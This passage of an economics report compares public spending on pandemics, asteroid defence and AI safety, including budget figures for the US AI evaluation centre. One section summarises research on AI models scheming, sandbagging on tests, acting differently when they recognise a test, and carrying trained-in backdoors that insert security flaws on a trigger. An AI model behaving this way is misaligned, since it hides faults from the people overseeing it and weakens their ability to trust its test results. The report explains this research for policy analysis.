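No government has run this programme, so its effectiveness is estimated with a model, as in Jones's work. Some of the model's inputs are also judgements. The economists assume an 80 percent chance that at least one vaccine succeeds, and that only 30 percent of capacity will be making a successful vaccine on the day regulators approve it. They take many supply figures from earlier work that relied on news reports and interviews with industry experts. But those experts had watched vaccine factories being built and converted, while Jones had no comparable experience to draw on when he chose his 0.5.

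Paying for reserve capacity also doesn't guarantee that it will work when needed. Emergent BioSolutions had contracts to hold vaccine capacity in reserve, but contamination at its plant kept it from supplying Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine as agreed. Glennerster and colleagues therefore recommend letting companies use the reserve factories to make other vaccines, which would show whether the factories work.

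One country could justify funding the programme alone. The United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, by building enough capacity for its own population. A country that owns factories can vaccinate its own people first, so it keeps a much larger share of the benefits than it would from AI safety research.

### Did better-prepared countries have fewer Covid-19 deaths?

Governments spend on much more than vaccine factories to prepare for pandemics, and Covid-19 offered a rough test of whether these preparations work overall. In October 2019, just before the pandemic, researchers published the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. If preparedness saves lives, countries with high scores should have lost fewer people.

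Early results pointed the other way. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the index and a similar World Health Organization (WHO) assessment with reported deaths per million up to July 2020. The two scores agreed closely with each other (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), but both correlated weakly and positively with deaths, at 0.31 and 0.37. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the relationship changed over time in the United Kingdom and the major European Union countries. Early in the pandemic, better-prepared countries had more deaths, with a correlation of 0.52. There was no relationship by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 better-prepared countries had fewer deaths, as expected, with a correlation of −0.55.

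Raw death counts are a poor measure of how well preparedness worked. Rich countries have high preparedness scores but also older populations, and the virus mainly killed old people. Countries with good health systems also count their dead more accurately. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries had more complete records, which makes their results look worse than they were.

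In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a 2022 study in *The Lancet*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues tried to remove these distortions for 177 countries. They used estimates of infections and deaths that correct for under-reporting, and adjusted death rates among the infected for age, income, body weight, smoking and other factors. None of the 12 preparedness measures they tested was meaningfully associated with infection rates or with deaths among the infected. Trust was more strongly associated with infection rates. If the associations are causal, raising people's trust in one another to Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections by about 40 percent, and raising trust in government to that level would have cut them by about 13 percent.

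A year later, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite for 183 countries in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, published in *BMJ Global Health*. For each country, they divided excess deaths (those above the number expected in a normal year) by the number of people who would have died if every age group had died at the American rate. A ratio of 2 means twice as many deaths as the country's age structure would predict. The index's correlation with excess deaths was 0.11 before this age adjustment and −0.39 after it. Holding income constant, a score five points higher went with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79.

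Bollyky and colleagues had already adjusted for under-reporting in the 2022 study, and for age when they studied deaths among the infected, so the 2023 study was not simply a correction for those factors. Both teams also used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. But the 2022 study measured infections and deaths per infection, while the 2023 study measured excess deaths per head, and the two held different factors constant. The choice of data matters just as much, because the link with the index disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced the institute's excess-death estimates with those of the WHO or *The Economist*.

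| Study | Deaths or infections measured | Relationship with preparedness scores |
|---|---|---|
| *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* | Reported deaths per million to July 2020 | Weak, more deaths where scores are higher |
| Goldschmidt | Reported deaths per head in large European countries | More deaths early on, fewer by July 2021 |
| Bollyky and colleagues | Adjusted infections, and deaths per infection, to September 2021 | No meaningful link |
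| Ledesma and colleagues, main analysis | Excess deaths adjusted for age, 2020 and 2021 | Fewer deaths where scores are higher |
| Ledesma and colleagues, WHO or *Economist* data | The same, from other estimates | No link |

Ledesma and colleagues conclude that preparing for pandemics reduces deaths, but a comparison between countries can't establish that, because well-governed countries may both score higher on the index and handle emergencies better for other reasons. Their own results suggest this, since the only part of the index whose link to deaths survived the change of data was the "risk environment", which covers government effectiveness, inequality and public confidence in government. That part also had the strongest link to deaths. This agrees with the finding on trust in *The Lancet*, and health spending can't quickly make a government effective. The United States had the highest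 score in the world, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study had a lower ratio of deaths. One of the co-authors, Christopher Isaac, also worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

These studies aren't evidence against building vaccine factories, since the index measures general capacity and few countries had such factories in 2020, but they weaken the claim that pandemic countermeasures are "clear". We know that vaccines prevent deaths, and we can estimate with some confidence the value of having them seven months earlier. But researchers still disagree about whether a larger preparedness budget lowers a country's death toll, even after a pandemic that supplied data from nearly every country.

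### What tests of AI safety methods measure

Researchers can often run cleaner controlled experiments on AI models than doctors can on people, because they can copy a model, train one copy differently and give both the same tasks. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported such an experiment on scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written set of principles against scheming before it acted. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it or deliberately doing badly on a test, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

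This is a large effect in a careful test, and it supports the claim that the training reduces a measured fault. But the researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising that it was being tested. Its written reasoning often showed that it did, and when they varied this awareness, covert actions became rarer as awareness rose and more common as it fell.

Training can also hide a fault without removing it. In a 2024 experiment called *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and other researchers, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained the models against examples that provoked it, the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely and so behaved well in more of the tests.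 A falling fault rate therefore can't show whether a model has become safer or its faults have become harder to detect. The researchers planted this fault, so the experiment doesn't show that models develop such faults on their own.

Medical researchers use the term "surrogate outcome" for a measurement that stands in for the harm they care about. A drug can, for example, lower cholesterol and still fail to prevent heart attacks. Vaccine trials avoid much of this problem because they count illness among people exposed to the actual virus. Every test of AI safety relies on a surrogate because an AI catastrophe has never occurred.

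If the risk of an AI catastrophe were proportional to the rate of covert actions in such tests, giving every advanced model this training would remove 97 percent of the risk. If only a tenth of the risk came from such behaviour, the training would remove a little under 10 percent. If catastrophe would come only from models that can recognise a test, it might remove nothing. The experiment is compatible with all three cases, so the effectiveness to use in a cost-benefit test could be anywhere between 0 and 97 percent.

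Even so, the result can support a small budget. In the break-even comparison, a $10 billion programme had to remove 0.03 percent of a 1 percent risk. If all the programme did was spread this training, it would break even with a 1-in-3,000 chance that the full effect carried over to real catastrophes. A $3 trillion programme would need a chance of about 1 in 11. Someone who doubts that laboratory results carry over can reasonably support the smaller programme but not the larger one.

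Government funding for the small programme might add nothing, though, because OpenAI helped develop this training and has its own reasons to use it. Any estimate of what the funding buys should count only the safety beyond what the company would have provided anyway.

### From safety effort to catastrophe risk

Economists who need a number for effectiveness have to assume a link between safety work and catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds one in terms of compute, the processing power that AI companies divide between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. In his starting scenario, these uses take 45, 50 and 5 percent. Safety research accumulates knowledge, which lowers all later danger, at a rate proportional to

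*y*(*s*) = ½ + ½ × √(*s* / 0.05)

Here *s* is the share of compute used for safety. Half of the learning happens without any dedicated compute, for instance by studying models already in use. The other half depends on safety compute, which has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Gan then estimates how much a unit of this knowledge reduces the danger, using a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group puts the probability of losing control of AI at 75 percent if companies develop it at full speed and 40 percent under a more cautious regime, which Gan treats as a 12-month pause at the start. For the probability to fall that far, a year of safety work at the ordinary 5 percent share has to remove nearly two-thirds of all later danger.

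With these settings, a plan that takes compute from customers and spends most of it on safety early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. Customers give up services worth about 2.1 months of what they would otherwise receive over the 18 months. If the company spread the same sacrifice evenly, it would roughly triple the safety share. With the elasticity of 0.01 in Jones's first calculation, tripling safety spending would lower the risk by only about 1 percent of its starting value.

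Neither economist had any evidence to fit, so the thirtyfold gap between a fall of a third and a fall of 1 percent comes from their assumptions. Gan calls his results a conditional scenario, not estimates. If we assume the 12-month pause would lower the probability only from 75 to 70 percent, a year of safety work removes about a seventh of the later danger, and every benefit in his results shrinks accordingly. His model can show how the best allocation changes with the assumptions, but a government can't use it to find out what safety research achieves.

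### Can more public money buy more safety research?

Even if we knew that safety research works, a government could find it hard to turn money into research, because few people are qualified and companies pay them well. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the government, has difficulty recruiting testers because they could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). He wanted enough money to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", after which they could return to industry.

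His remarks support a bigger budget but also suggest a limit to how fast it can grow. If the number of capable evaluators is fixed in the short run, extra money mainly raises their pay and moves them from companies to the government. That move may be worthwhile, because an independent evaluator has less reason than an employee to overlook a fault, but the amount of safety work grows by less than the budget does.

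The scale of the problem depends on the size of the programme. Suppose one researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing. A $10 billion programme spread over ten years would employ 1,000 people, about 5 percent as many as the published AI researchers whom AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey. Spending 1 percent of GDP, or $310 billion a year, would employ 310,000, more than fifteen times as many as AI Impacts contacted. A government could hire the 1,000 in a few years by training graduates and recruiting from neighbouring fields. It would have to spend most of the $310 billion on something other than people.

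Computing power for safety research is the obvious candidate for government spending because money can buy it quickly. Gan cites a figure from Anthropic that safety took about 6 percent of the company's research compute in one week of 2026, which leaves plenty of room to expand. However, his learning rule implies rapidly diminishing returns, and some safety research also makes models more capable. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. If such work speeds up AI development, part of the public money increases the danger it was meant to reduce.

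The vaccine programme suggests a reason to spend some of the money early anyway. Glennerster and colleagues find advance factories worthwhile largely because nobody can build enough of them during a pandemic at any price. Researchers also take a long time to train, so a government that waits for a clear sign of danger from AI may be unable to get the ones it needs, however much it spends. This argument supports funding training and steady careers now, on a scale that universities and institutes can absorb, but does little to justify a sudden increase to hundreds of billions.

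### When the cost is slower progress

Much of what people propose for AI safety wouldn't appear in a government budget. In his comments on Jones, Lashkari points out that most of the measures Bengio and colleagues recommended in 2024 would also affect how AI develops. For example, a company that must prove its model safe before releasing it will release it later. In Jones's model, society chooses how much to spend on safety, and in an earlier model of his, it chooses how intensively to use AI. Lashkari questions whether society can make these choices separately.

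If a safety measure delays AI, most of its cost is lost growth. Suppose AI would add one percentage point a year to economic growth. Postponing it by a year would leave output about 1 percent lower in each later year, a loss of about $3 trillion over a decade in the United States. That is as much as the largest programme in the break-even comparison, though the government may spend nothing. To break even, the delay must therefore also remove about 9 percent of a 1 percent risk. If a year of safety work removes nearly two-thirds of the later danger, as Gan assumes, a one-year pause is easily worth its cost. If it removes only a seventh, the pause is narrowly worth it, and a government that also counted the delayed medical advances could reasonably reject it.

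A slower pace doesn't always reduce danger, either. In Gan's scenario, half of the danger comes from having a powerful system in use, and that half grows with each month companies stay at a given level of capability. Slower development gives safety research more time but lengthens that exposure. It may also let a rival overtake, which is why Gan limits every delay to 12 months. Slowing down is also difficult. A company that halves the compute it uses for capability research finishes only 4.1 months late on an 18-month schedule, because its remaining compute keeps growing and research speed falls proportionally less than compute.

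The Covid-19 benchmark of 4 percent of GDP measures lost output, not public spending, so it is a better guide to an AI slowdown than to a government budget. Even for a slowdown the comparison is loose, because households in 2020 gave up things they were used to having, while a slowdown would delay or prevent gains they had not yet received. Lashkari adds that the costs of fighting Covid-19 were better defined than those of reducing AI risk.

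### Making AI companies pay

AI companies create the risk that governments would be paying to reduce, so charging or restricting those companies might replace some of the public spending. By contrast, companies sold Covid-19 vaccines for $6 to $40, while Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that the capacity to produce one course a year was worth $5,800 to society in early 2021. Because vaccine companies earn so little of that value, they build too few factories, and governments can correct this by paying them. An AI developer keeps the revenue from a more powerful system but bears only a small part of the danger, so a government can use liability, taxes or rules to make the developer bear more of it.

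Liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes, works well for moderate harms. If an AI system caused 1,000 deaths, damages of $10 million each would come to $10 billion, which a large company could pay and would try to avoid. Liability is much weaker against catastrophes because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a system with a 1 percent chance of killing all 340 million Americans. At the same $10 million per death, the expected loss is $34 trillion, but the company's expected payment is at most $10 billion, about 1/3,400 of that. If the event killed everyone, the company would pay nothing, because nobody would be left to sue. Liability could still reduce catastrophic risk indirectly if the precautions that prevent small failures also prevent large ones.

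A government can collect a tax before any harm occurs. The tax on AI chips that Jones suggests would make development more expensive and raise money for research, but a company would pay the same tax on a chip that trains a dangerous model as on one that answers customers' questions. Gan also cites Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), who show that taxes fall short when developers hold different beliefs about the risk.

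Rules can act on the dangerous activity itself. A regulator could, for example, require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety. In Gan's analysis, the public would bear the burden as customers rather than as taxpayers. If a company takes the compute from customers, they lose services now. If it takes the compute from capability research, they wait longer for better models and for the compute that this research will eventually free. In his baseline, taking it from capability research is the smaller loss only if customers would receive less than about 64 percent of all compute once development is complete. Accounts from one leading company suggest that it devotes a larger share of its compute to research than he assumed. With that mix, taking compute from capability research is the smaller loss whatever share customers would eventually receive.

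Gan assumes a regulator that can see how a company uses its compute and can enforce the required shares. Seeing how compute is used is partly realistic, since chips are easy to detect and count, and cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Distinguishing safety research from capability research is much harder. A company required to devote a share of its compute to safety would have an incentive to relabel its ordinary research as safety research, and only someone who understood the work could challenge the label.

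### What remains for the public budget

Safety rules don't remove the need for public spending, because someone has to decide whether an AI model is safe to release. Companies that test their own models are judging products they want to sell, and any outside testers they pay depend on them for future contracts. Public evaluators avoid both conflicts, provided that the government can hire them and companies give them access.

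Basic research has a different justification. A method for reading a model's intentions, if anyone found one, would help every developer, including the finder's competitors. Each company therefore has reason to do less of this research than would be best for everyone, and to keep secret any results that give it an advantage. Liability and taxes would give companies more reason to make their own models safe, but would do little to encourage sharing.

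Public spending of this kind would be much smaller than the sums in Jones's model. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill to make it permanent, told the July hearing that it would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. That comes to $1 billion over ten years, which would break even if it saved 100 expected lives valued at $10 million each. If the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills every American is 1 percent over the decade, the evaluators would need to remove 0.003 percent of the risk to save that many, or 0.3 percent if the chance is 0.01 percent. A regulator that stopped the release of one dangerous model might achieve either, though the full cost would also include any economic growth it delayed.

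## What governments have spent on pandemics, asteroids and AI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, costs each American about three cents a year. If budgets reflect what people will pay for protection, Americans will pay almost nothing for this testing. Congress also spends less on pandemics and asteroids than cost-benefit estimates would support. People may value these protections less than the estimates assume, or politics may keep budgets below what people would accept. Whether a pandemic budget is a sensible target for AI depends partly on which explanation is right.

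### Requests, bills and enacted money

A president can only request money. An authorising bill limits what an agency may later receive, and an appropriation provides the money. The best-known figure for pandemic preparedness is the Biden administration's request, in its fiscal 2023 budget, for $88.2 billion over five years, which Shulman and Thornley doubled to cover a decade. Congress did not enact that programme and continued to fund preparedness through annual bills for several agencies, so no single line in the 2026 budget matches the request.

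The State Department's global health programmes received $9.4 billion in fiscal 2026, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026), but that money also pays for work against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. For fiscal 2027, Senate appropriators proposed $9.7 billion and House appropriators $8.8 billion. All of the Senate's proposed increase would go to the Global Fund, which works on those three diseases.

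In their instructions for fiscal 2026, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, lawmakers gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) "no less than" $55 million for AI research. "Up to" $10 million of that was for CAISI, which is part of NIST. CAISI also gets half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which brings its money for the year to about $15 million.

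H.R. 9363, the bill to make CAISI permanent, would authorise $20 million a year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the center needs. Transformer's sources instead say that a procedural rule keeps such bills within a ceiling set by House appropriators, currently $20 million, and that the rule stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. On either account, the $20 million is a poor measure of what Americans would pay.

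In November 2026 Senate appropriators released a draft bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no specific amount for CAISI. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that the committee's chair had not said when it would debate its bills, and that a stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December.

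| Programme | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pandemic preparedness | $88.2 billion ($17.6 billion a year) | Five years from fiscal 2023 | Request, not enacted |
| US State Department global health | $9.4 billion | Fiscal 2026 | Enacted, covers much besides pandemics |
| US State Department global health | $9.7 billion (Senate), $8.8 billion (House) | Fiscal 2027 | Bills |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Enacted |
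| CAISI with its loan | About $15 million | 2026 | Enacted money plus half the loan |
| CAISI under H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Bill, authorisation only |
| CAISI, Obernolte's estimate | $100 million a year | No fixed date | Amendment, withdrawn |
| NIST, including CAISI | $1.1 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Senate draft |
| UK AI Security Institute | Almost six times CAISI's funding | 2026 | Press report |
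| US asteroid defence | About $300 million | 2025 | Estimated spending |

Transformer's ratio implies a budget of nearly $90 million for the British institute if the ratio counts CAISI's loan, and nearly $60 million if it doesn't. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, so it spends nearly thirty times as much per head either way. The pandemic request would have cost each American $52 a year, and asteroid defence costs 88 cents.

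### What asteroid spending implies about the value of a life

The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, used asteroid defence to test Jones's argument. She accepts his main conclusion, that society should invest significantly to reduce the danger from AI, but doubts that his benchmarks show what people will pay to prevent extinction. Neither Covid-19 nor the ordinary uses of the value of a statistical life (VSL), such as car and aircraft safety, involve extinction, and in all of them the people who pay also get much of the benefit. Asteroid defence is closer to AI safety in both respects, because a large enough impact could kill everyone and a country that deflects an asteroid also protects the rest of the planet.

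In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find and track at least 90 percent of nearby objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, when NASA received funds for a test mission called DART and set up an office for planetary defence. In 2022 DART changed the path of an asteroid that was large enough to destroy a city but posed no threat to Earth.

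Chevalier starts with two annual probabilities from NASA. The chance of an impact that might end civilisation is 1 in 700,000. The chance of a smaller "city-killer" impact somewhere on Earth is 1 in 20,000, and she multiplies it by 2 percent, because the United States covers about that share of the Earth's surface:

1/700,000 + 0.02 × 1/20,000 ≈ 2.4 in a million per year

She guesses that the programme has permanently halved this risk. Over ten years, that lowers each American's chance of death by 12 in a million, which would save about 4,100 expected lives among 340 million people. She puts the cost at $3 billion. This is a high estimate, since by her count the United States spent less than $2 billion from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. That is about $730,000 per life saved, which she rounds to $0.75 million. Jones's benchmark, after he adjusts it for the years a person has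 left, is $7.5 million.

Her arithmetic is right, but she assumes that a city-killer hitting the United States would kill every American. If it killed 1 percent of them, 3.4 million people, the implied value would rise to $1.2 million. Many people might also survive a collapse of civilisation. The largest uncertainty is how much of the risk the programme removed. DART moved an asteroid of city-killer size, which is weak evidence that anyone could deflect one large enough to end civilisation.

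| Assumptions | American lives saved in ten years | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Chevalier's own | 4,100 | $0.73 million |
| A city-killer kills 1% of Americans | 2,400 | $1.2 million |
| The same, and a collapse of civilisation kills half of them | 1,200 | $2.4 million |
| A city-killer kills 1%, and the programme halves only the city-killer risk | 17 | $176 million |

The last row is too pessimistic, since NASA also searches for larger objects and DART taught engineers something about deflecting them. But it shows that we can't infer a value of life from a budget without first assuming how effective the spending is. American asteroid spending would match the $7.5 million benchmark if it had removed about 8 percent of the risk from the largest asteroids. Chevalier guesses that it removed half, but nobody has measured the share.

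She notes that her method assumes each dollar buys as much protection as the last. The implied value would be higher if later dollars bought less, if DART did better than Congress expected when it paid for the mission, or if she included the cost of continued monitoring. She still thinks spending is probably low by the standards of the VSL, and it would take several of these corrections together to close a tenfold gap.

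Public support for asteroid defence doesn't show that people want more spent on it. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, according to Chevalier, 60 percent of American adults put asteroid defence at the top of NASA's priorities, and only 9 percent thought NASA shouldn't do it at all. It receives about $300 million, roughly 1 percent of NASA's budget. The Moon programme, Artemis, received $7.78 billion in fiscal 2026, about 26 times as much, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. But Pew didn't ask people to give anything up for asteroid defence, and a top priority doesn't have to be expensive, so respondents may think $300 million is enough.

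### Protection that a country cannot keep to itself

Vaccines have high appropriability, since a country that pays for them can reserve them for its own citizens. Protection against extinction can't be reserved in this way. If American research makes it less likely that an AI system kills everyone, it lowers the risk for a farmer in Kenya as much as for a taxpayer in Ohio.

This matters less for the United States than its share of the world's population suggests. Americans are about 4 percent of that population, so they would be about the same share of the lives saved, but governments usually put a higher money value on a life in a rich country. If an American life is valued at $10 million and the average life worldwide at the $1.3 million Glennerster and colleagues use, the United States gets about a third of the money value of preventing extinction.

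A programme that lowers the chance that AI kills everyone from 1 percent to 0.99 percent would save an expected 34,000 American lives, worth $340 billion, and 820,000 lives worldwide, worth about $1.07 trillion. If the programme costs $100 billion, the United States should pay for it alone. If it costs $700 billion, the world still gains, but the United States would lose by paying alone, so the programme will go ahead only if other countries contribute. The fact that much of the benefit goes to other countries may therefore lead to too little spending on very large programmes, but it hardly explains why Congress gives CAISI only $10 million.

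Other countries might leave the cost to the United States, which economists call free riding, and asteroid spending fits this description. Europe's Hera mission, launched in 2024 to inspect the asteroid that DART struck, cost about $398 million over several years. Chevalier's generous estimate of European spending is $193 million a year, about half the American amount per head. European incomes and VSL estimates are also about half as high, so Europe falls about as far below its benchmark as the United States does. Countries outside Europe and the United States spend hardly anything. If the American and European programmes together halve the risk from the largest asteroids, the world pays about $84,000 for each expected life saved, roughly a fifteenth of the global average VSL.

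Britain spends far more per head on AI risks than the United States, where most of the leading companies are. Free riding alone doesn't explain this, because a smaller country receives a smaller share of the benefit and can rely on a larger one to pay. Britain may expect other returns, such as influence over those companies or a reputation for expertise. Some of the spending may also protect Britain in particular, since its institute works with the country's cyber security agency. A government that secures its own power grid against AI-run attacks keeps most of the benefit, whereas protection against extinction benefits every country.

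Chevalier thinks international incentives may be worse for AI than for asteroids, because a country can profit from building powerful AI while others hold back, whereas nobody profits from leaving an asteroid on course. If the United States and other rich countries pay for safety research, the rest can use the results without contributing. If the United States instead restricts its companies, other countries may speed up their own work and increase the danger. She expects the temptation to speed up to be strongest where people are poorer and value immediate growth more. If rivals added back half of the risk that an American restriction removed, the restriction could cost only half as much and still pass the same test.

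Countries do sometimes cooperate. Europe's Hera mission is checking the results of an American mission, and NASA appointed American scientists to take part in it. For AI, CAISI and the British institute have agreed to share research and testing. But Chevalier calls such AI efforts new and controversial, and she wants economists to study which institutions could raise the large sums that Jones has in mind.

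### Why budgets may fall short of what people would pay

Even protection that benefits only the country paying for it may get too little money if voters don't reward politicians for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared US election returns with federal disaster spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparedness. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 in damage, so the government was underspending on it because preparedness won no votes. Disaster victims can see the relief they receive, but a family may never learn that a levee kept its house from flooding.

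The finding concerns floods and storms, and it applies more directly to pandemics than to AI. After a pandemic, a government can send cheques and buy vaccines, and voters can reward it for doing so. If AI killed everyone, there would be no one left to help, so a politician couldn't make up for neglecting AI safety with relief spending afterwards. That leaves only spending on prevention, which voters tend not to reward.

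Most voters also have no way to judge whether their government spends enough on a risk of uncertain size. Chevalier considers this a particular problem for AI. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's path and update the chance of a collision as they collect data. Their estimate for 2024 YR4, an asteroid large enough to destroy a city, peaked at 3 percent in February 2025 before further observations ruled out the danger. No comparable measurements exist for AI, so voters can't tell whether spending $10 million is far too little or a waste.

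Budgets tend to rise after an alarm. NASA's budget for planetary defence grew by more than 4,000 percent in ten years, according to the title of a Planetary Society article that Chevalier cites. It grew because officials and legislators changed their minds about the danger, or about what money could do, not because Americans came to value their lives that much more. A budget that can change so much without any change in how people value safety is a bad guide to that value in any single year.

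A similar pattern may be starting for AI. CAISI received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop. At the House hearing in July 2026, one day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, Obernolte said the attack underscored the urgency of CAISI's work. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that he expects long lulls broken by short bursts of legislation when something frightens people. Such bursts can produce money, but only after a scare, which would be too late if an AI system permanently escaped control.

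The length of a funding commitment also matters, because money that might lapse makes it harder to recruit researchers. The same would be true of AI evaluators. According to KFF, the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill keeps money for HIV programmes available for five years and most other global health money for two. Money for the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against new epidemics, is available under the bill for only one year.

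The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate in that month's elections. But the question combined AI with data centres, which people oppose for their use of power and water, so the result doesn't show how many voters were thinking of a catastrophe. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and their plans centre on investigations. Outside groups want companies to report safety incidents and the government to have the power to block dangerous models. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI safety caucus, partly to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Little of this would be recorded as preparedness spending.

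Government budgets also leave out the costs that governments impose on companies. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. If those decisions cost the companies and their customers even $1 billion, that is a hundred times CAISI's annual appropriation. We can't treat all of that cost as willingness to pay for safety, though, because Transformer describes the Anthropic decision as the outcome of a contest for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders, in which CAISI's tests seem to have mattered little.

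### Do low budgets reveal low willingness to pay?

A simpler explanation for all these small budgets is that people don't want to pay more. Asteroid defence is good evidence for this, because the danger is not controversial, no industry lobbies against the work, and the public approves. If people valued protection from extinction at the combined value of all the lives at stake, a politician could win support by offering more of it, but few have tried. Chevalier raises the possibility that people see extinction as less bad than the total of the individual deaths, which would undermine the way Jones extends the VSL.

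Anyone who blames every low budget on politics cannot find out whether people want less spending, and explaining low budgets by voter behaviour can lead to this mistake. Healy and Malhotra could test their explanation by comparing how voters responded to two kinds of spending, but there has been almost no spending against AI catastrophe for voters to respond to.

A budget gives only a lower bound on willingness to pay. If the United States chose carefully and Chevalier's guess about effectiveness is right, buying asteroid protection at $0.73 million per life shows that it would pay at least that much. To find an upper bound, we need evidence of protections that it turned down.

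Congress largely left its 2005 asteroid mandate unfunded for about a decade. It also turned down the $88.2 billion for pandemics, which came to about $17.6 billion a year. Suppose that money would have cut the 1 percent yearly chance of a Covid-scale pandemic by a fifth, the reduction that Shulman and Thornley think their larger package could easily achieve. It would have saved 2,400 expected lives a year at about $7.4 million each. A legislator who used Jones's figure of $7.5 million per life and counted only deaths would have been almost indifferent, so the refusal does not show that Congress placed a low value on life. If the lost output and other harm in the $16 trillion estimate for Covid-19 are counted too, the benefit would have been $32 billion a year, and a legislator who accepted that figure should have voted for the money.

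Vaccine factories are a clearer case. No government has built the advance capacity that Glennerster and colleagues propose, although on their estimates it would pay for itself even if lives had no monetary value. The United States could keep most of the benefit of its own factories, so free riding doesn't explain their absence either. If we inferred willingness to pay from the missing factories, we would have to conclude that Americans put a negative value on survival. Legislators may have doubted the estimates, but the factories would be worth building even if the estimates were far too high, so inattention and weak electoral rewards are more plausible explanations.

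The $100 million proposed for CAISI is weaker evidence of willingness to pay, even though a budget of that size would have to remove only a tiny share of a 1 percent risk to break even. Obernolte withdrew the amendment without a vote, so Congress never decided whether the protection was worth the price.

### Pandemic budgets as a target for AI

If politics keeps budgets below willingness to pay, the money enacted for pandemics is too low a target for AI. Using the $88.2 billion request instead would mean spending $17.6 billion a year, about 1,800 times CAISI's appropriation, but it would also apply officials' beliefs about pandemics to AI. The request came after a pandemic had killed about a million Americans, when interest in preparedness was unusually high, so it is better evidence of how much a government will propose after a disaster than of how much AI safety is worth.

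If low budgets instead reflect low willingness to pay, asteroid defence is the better comparison. Chevalier's figures imply a price of about $250 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in the chance that everyone dies, which we can apply to AI. The table applies four values of a life to a programme that lowers the chance of extinction from AI over ten years by 0.01 percentage points, and to one that lowers it by 0.001 points.

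| Value of an American life | Most to spend per year for 0.01 points | Most to spend per year for 0.001 points |
|---|---|---|
| $0.75 million (Chevalier) | $2.6 billion | $260 million |
| $1.2 million (Chevalier, with fewer deaths from a city-killer) | $4.1 billion | $410 million |
| $7.5 million (Jones) | $26 billion | $2.6 billion |
| $10 million (typical of US agencies) | $34 billion | $3.4 billion |

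All these sums are far below the $310 billion a year that Jones's threshold of 1 percent of GDP implies. At the price implied by asteroid spending, a budget that large would be justified only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than a full percentage point, which is impossible if the risk is 1 percent. Taken at face value, Chevalier's evidence rules out such a budget.

It doesn't support the present budget. Even at the asteroid price, the weaker programme in the table would be worth about 17 times what CAISI has this year, including its loan. Someone could defend a budget of $15 million by arguing that more money would barely reduce the risk, or that the risk is tiny. Either argument needs evidence about AI, which can't come from what Americans have spent on asteroids or refused to spend on pandemics.

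## Surveys on whether people value all deaths alike

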